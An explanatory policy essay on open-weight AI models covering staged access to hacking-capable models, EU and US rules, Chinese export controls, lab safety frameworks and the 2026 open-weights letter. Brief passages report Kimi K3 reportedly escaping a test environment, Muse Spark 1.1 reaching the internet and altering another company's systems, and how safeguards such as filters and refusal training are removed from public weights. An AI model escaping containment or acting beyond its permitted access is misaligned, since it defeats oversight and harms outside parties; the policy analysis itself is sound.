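When a developer publishes weights, everyone can get them at the same time. With staged access, the developer chooses who gets a powerful model first, and that choice can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a developer gives early access to one of two companies that sell payroll software. That company can use the model to find and fix flaws in its software privately, while attackers may find the other company's flaws before it does. Customers then have a reason to prefer the first company, even if its programmers are no better.

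The developer of a model that can break into software has to restrict who gets access, because the model helps attackers as soon as they have it. To protect as many people as possible, the developer should start with the organisations whose software the most people use, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. But this rule also favours companies that are already large. The developer has an even greater advantage, since it can use the model first.

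Those left out have objected. Tang Jie of Z.ai criticised "high walls" around AI while selling a competing model. Hugging Face had the more practical complaint that commercial models refused to help it investigate the July break-in. The American government can also overrule a developer that wants to include foreign organisations.

OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models. This is fairer than access by invitation because any organisation can apply, but the developer still decides whom to accept.

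Early access gives companies only a short advantage if an open-weight model catches up, as GLM-5.3 largely did with Mythos Preview after about five months. But a new closed model may arrive soon afterwards. If one came out every six months and open-weight developers always took five months to match it, companies with early access would be ahead for five months out of every six. Open weights would still matter to everyone else, because without them they might never get a model that capable.

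Someone other than the developer could choose the early users. Seger and colleagues suggested democratically chosen boards for decisions about AI, and Mozilla proposed an independent mediator for researchers' access. Similar bodies could decide who gets hacking tools, though neither proposal was designed for that.

| Who chooses | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model best and can act quickly | May favour good customers and exclude rivals or critics |
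| A government | Answers to voters and knows about threats the developer doesn't | Will probably put its own citizens first |
| An independent board | Has less to gain from the choice | Needs the developer's information, and may be slow |

An independent board seems best suited to setting the general rules, which it could do before a model is ready, but less suited to reviewing hundreds of applications in a week while attackers were catching up. A developer could review those under the board's rules, for example by ranking applicants by how many people depend on their software and how quickly they can repair it. The rules could also reserve places for volunteers who maintain free software and for public services in other countries, which a developer has less commercial reason to include. If the developer had to give reasons for each refusal, an excluded company could at least show that a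 less suitable rival had been accepted.

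## The rules that laws and laboratories attach to each kind of openness

Developers still make most decisions about who can use an AI system. But some laws and voluntary codes now set different rules for open systems, and they define "open" differently. The oldest of these codes cover research papers.

### Norms for publishing research

In May 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, made six recommendations for publishing AI research responsibly. It asked researchers to disclose more about, and routinely discuss, the possible consequences of their work. It asked research managers to review those consequences early in a project and commend staff who point out harmful ones. It also asked conferences and journals to consider the consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for papers that look risky.

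These norms left the decision to publish with the authors and relied on peer review, which most papers already go through and in which a reviewer can ask for changes before publication. Model weights don't go through peer review, so Stability AI and Meta could put Stable Diffusion and Llama 2 online when they chose, without a conference's approval. In 2024 the Partnership published separate guidance for open models. Tse and colleagues report that it covers hosting services and companies that adapt models as well as the original developers, because each can reduce risk in different ways.

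### The European exemption

Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, but it waives some of them for models under a "free and open-source" licence. A model qualifies if its developer lets anyone use, change and distribute it, and publishes its weights along with information about its architecture and how to use it. The developer does not have to publish the training data or code to qualify. The Act's standard is therefore close to the G7's "Open Weights AI" and much looser than the Open Source AI Definition.

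| Duty | Ordinary model | Qualifying open source model | Any model with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

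The waived duties are ones that publication supposedly makes unnecessary. Publishing a model reveals its size but not the problems its developer found in testing. A company building a medical product on the model needs to know about those problems even if it can download the weights.

A developer can lose the exemption because of its licence terms. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that limit use to research or require large users to get separate permission, but allow proportionate restrictions to protect public safety. Llama 2 would not qualify because of its limit of 700 million monthly users. Kimi K3 probably wouldn't either, since large hosts have to sign a separate agreement. GLM-5.3 is harder to classify. Z.ai could defend its security review as a safety measure, but the clause depends on a host's revenue, not on how the host uses the model.

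The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, whatever their licence. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of a model's training calculations is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it trained on.

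| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated calculations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

R1 was the stronger of the two at reasoning, and its later training added comparatively little computation. It stays well below the threshold because it uses only a small part of its 671 billion weights for each token. The Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities, but someone has to notice them first, and by then the weights may be public.

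Developers of models above the threshold must also protect them from theft. Under the code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance, this duty ends when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download them. The duty to track serious incidents continues, although the developer can no longer see most of what users do.

Someone who alters a model can legally become its provider. Tse and colleagues describe the test as whether the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a simpler measure, whether the alteration took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations, costing many millions of dollars. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards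 at a few thousand dollars. Removing safeguards can make a model more dangerous, but it takes too little computation to count as a significant change under the Commission's measure.

### American policy

American policy on open weights has changed less than the reasons for it. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act, but not to restrict open weights yet because the evidence did not justify restrictions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that this agency and UK AISI both recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to withhold them.

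TechTarget describes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as promising to cut regulation and promote open source models. The plan left release decisions to developers and treated open models mainly as a way to make American technology the world's standard.

Export rules favour published weights as well, partly by accident. They exclude "published" information and fundamental research, as Lawfare explains, so a professor doesn't need a licence to publish a paper that foreigners will read. In January 2025 the Biden administration followed the same principle when it issued controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted public weights. The Trump administration dropped the controls that May. The principle suits papers, which give foreign readers only ideas, but weights give them a working model. Under such a rule, a company may need a licence to send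 its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic then needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Harvard Law Review considers it unsettled whether a company "exports" anything by answering a foreigner's prompt.

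Lawfare calls this the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips, and notes that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day, promising borderless access. The order worked immediately only because Anthropic ran every copy of the model.

An executive order of 2 June provided for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order gives the Treasury the lead in securing their deployment, with the defence and homeland security departments. On 4 August the White House showed companies its framework for the reviews. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the framework does not apply to open-source or open-weight models, citing three people familiar with the policy.

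Other reports describe a narrower exemption. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) both refer to American open-weight models, and Xinhua adds that these could face review later if their abilities improve sharply. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check which account is right.

Exempting open-weight models from government review can have odd results. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) compares two versions of Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet because of a tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would exempt it from review even though it might misbehave in the same way and Meta could not withdraw it.

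By October, the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models, but Congress was considering limits on what the government buys. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two proposals. A House bill would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them. The Senate's defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from at least ten Chinese companies, along with "derivative models", which include models trained on the output of those companies' models. This could cover some models with American origins, such as the two smaller versions of R1 that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's output.

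These proposals would reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers but do little about misuse. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on federal purchases would not have affected that attacker.

### China's draft export controls

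Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, both open and closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the options ranged from registering basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that China already has a catalogue of technologies whose export is either banned or requires a licence, and that exporting an unlisted technology requires only a registered contract.

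On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open source releases. The controls would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not letting foreigners use one through a website, app or API. Open source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that a developer would still need permission before publishing a listed technology for the first time.

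The draft is almost the reverse of the American order of June, which restricted the use of a hosted model. China would leave hosted use alone and control the transfer of the model itself. This makes sense for Beijing because a Chinese company that hosts its model keeps the weights and can cut foreigners off later. Under these rules, neither country tries to recover what is already public, so GLM-5.3 would stay available whatever the final list contains, though its successor might not be available.

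### Laboratory rules that need a host

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frontier safety policies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes these as sets of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model's abilities have crossed a threshold in an area such as biological weapons, the developer applies safeguards it chose in advance. At a lower threshold, it might limit the model to verified users, and at a higher one, it might keep the model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. There is little evidence yet about whether companies will keep these commitments under pressure.

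Many of the safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. The table draws on an analysis by Tse and colleagues, who looked for this problem in an earlier framework for frontier models by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who users are | The developer approves accounts | Works only where a host or download site chooses to check |
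| Filtering requests and answers | Every request passes through the filter | Anyone running the model can switch it off |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer sees the requests | Fails for private copies |
| Marking output as AI-generated | The host adds the mark | Users can leave it out or train it away |
| Going back to an earlier version | The developer controls every copy | Existing copies keep working |
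| Training the model to refuse | Only the weights | Comes with each copy, but fine-tuning can remove it |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Only the weights | Comes with each copy, and attackers have to supply the missing knowledge |

If a developer counts the first five safeguards when it judges a model safe to offer, it cannot use the same threshold for publishing the weights. Suppose filters and account bans prevent 90% of the harm a hosted model would otherwise cause. An open-weight model without them would then do as much harm even if it were only a tenth as dangerous. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models. They also want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could turn the weights into, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss.

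Their framework, published in November 2026, sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model if versions without safeguards would also be acceptable. They should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should not release red-zone models until someone has reassessed them.

The yellow zone is the difficult one because identity checks and monitoring may make a model's risks tolerable during the early stages, but they stop working once anyone can download the weights. A developer should therefore be able to move a model into the green zone before publishing its weights. Tse and colleagues do not say which zone GLM-5.3, their example of staged release, was in when Z.ai published its weights.

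The framework also leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways people can no longer correct. It does so on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than it is with closed models. The evidence is thin, but the exclusion seems premature. MacCarthy cites security researchers who say that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment. If a hosted model did this repeatedly, its developer could shut it down, but the developer could not shut down copies that others had downloaded.

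For models that are already public, Tse and colleagues propose that download sites and hosting companies check users and watch for misuse. This would help with people who use those services, but it would work less well for altered models, because the original's usage restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads a new version.

### The most open option the evidence supports

The American AI company Thinking Machines has a rule for choosing between hosting a model and publishing it. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026), the company says it will choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. The evidence has to cover both the model, including what it can do without its guardrails, and how well prepared other people are to defend themselves. Monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders can come before public weights. If a model is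 too risky to publish now, the company may publish it once defences have improved.

The company had recently published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its staff tested them for knowledge of weapons and hacking, willingness to follow harmful requests, and responses to harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which covered weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which covered scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous they could become. It concluded that publishing them was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

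Inkling was a fairly easy case because, as Thinking Machines acknowledges, it was not among the most capable models. A model near the frontier would test the rule better, especially if the results were ambiguous and a competitor was about to publish. Comparing each new model with existing open-weight models also allows small increases in risk to accumulate over many releases. Publication cannot be undone if later evidence shows a problem, so the last step should require stronger evidence than the earlier ones.

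### The July 2026 letter and the reply

Thinking Machines published its policy during a debate over whether Washington should restrict open models. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, describes growing speculation that the Trump administration would do so, partly because of the popularity of Chinese models. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter opposing the idea. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face.

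Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories to the letter by 2 August. A day later the version on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon. DoorDash signed while two House committees were investigating its use of Chinese models. Neither Anthropic nor Thinking Machines is on the list, though Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) names Thinking Machines as a founding member of an alliance for open models that Nvidia launched on 27 July.

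The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and let customers control their own data. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of the weights. But they think a ban is the wrong response, because defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

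The letter opens with the history of open source software and later cites it as evidence that transparency can make technology more secure. This is the "many eyes" argument again, which applies better to finding a model's faults than to fixing them.

Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, he argued, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He had three other proposals:

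- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- stopping industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of someone else's
- requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its view of attack and defence. He worried that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years. He also rejected what he took to be a claim that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop. The signatories made a slightly weaker claim, that safety "may depend" on giving more people the ability to test models. But they stated without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability, and they offered no evidence about biology.

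Both sides want testing but would act on it at different times. The letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for a demonstrated harm is more reasonable with a hosted model, because the developer can still change or withdraw it.

Most of the companies had money at stake.

| Company | Signed? | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
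| Nvidia | Yes | Sells chips, and benefits when more people run models |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | Rent out computers that can run open-weight models |
| DoorDash | Yes | Saves money by using open-weight models |
| OpenAI, Google | Yes | Sell access to closed models, but also publish some open-weight ones |
| Anthropic | No | Sells access to closed models, which compete with cheaper open ones |
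| Thinking Machines | No | Publishes open-weight models and sells a fine-tuning service |

These interests do not fully explain the positions. OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though open-weight models compete with their main products, perhaps because it does not oblige them to publish anything. Anthropic opposed a ban that would have shut Chinese rivals out of American businesses. But its proposals on chips and distillation would slow those rivals, and mandatory tests would probably be harder for open-weight models to pass than for models protected by a host's safeguards. The Next Web quotes a critic who attributes Anthropic's reluctance to its "corporate economic strategy", but notes that Amodei had for years made the same argument about losing control of weights.

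### What happens to a model that fails

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, takes a position between the two. He calls a ban on open-weight models "a terrible idea" but wants them to face the same government review as closed ones, and he would outlaw any model that failed. Critics say outlawing a model could not work, since weights spread around the world within minutes. He replies that people depend on download sites such as Hugging Face and on rented computers, which American law can reach. Agreements with other governments, above all China's, would have to cover the rest.

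Simon Hedlin expects open weights to need their own safety rules. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), he also proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for safety and performance. He argues that China would take American proposals for joint rules more seriously if the United States had advanced open-weight models that had to follow them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) puts less emphasis on rules for releases, opposes export controls, and favors relying more on the companies that provide access to models.

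How well MacCarthy's ban would work depends partly on a model's size. Few attackers own computers that can run GLM-5.3 well, so cloud companies could make it much harder to use. But people can run a small image generator on a gaming computer without a cloud company, and a ban at one download site may move the model to another, as happened with Civitai's models of real people. The ban would also help most if models were reviewed before their weights were released. For most of the strongest open-weight models, that would require developers in China to cooperate, which is why both MacCarthy and Amodei want Beijing to take part.
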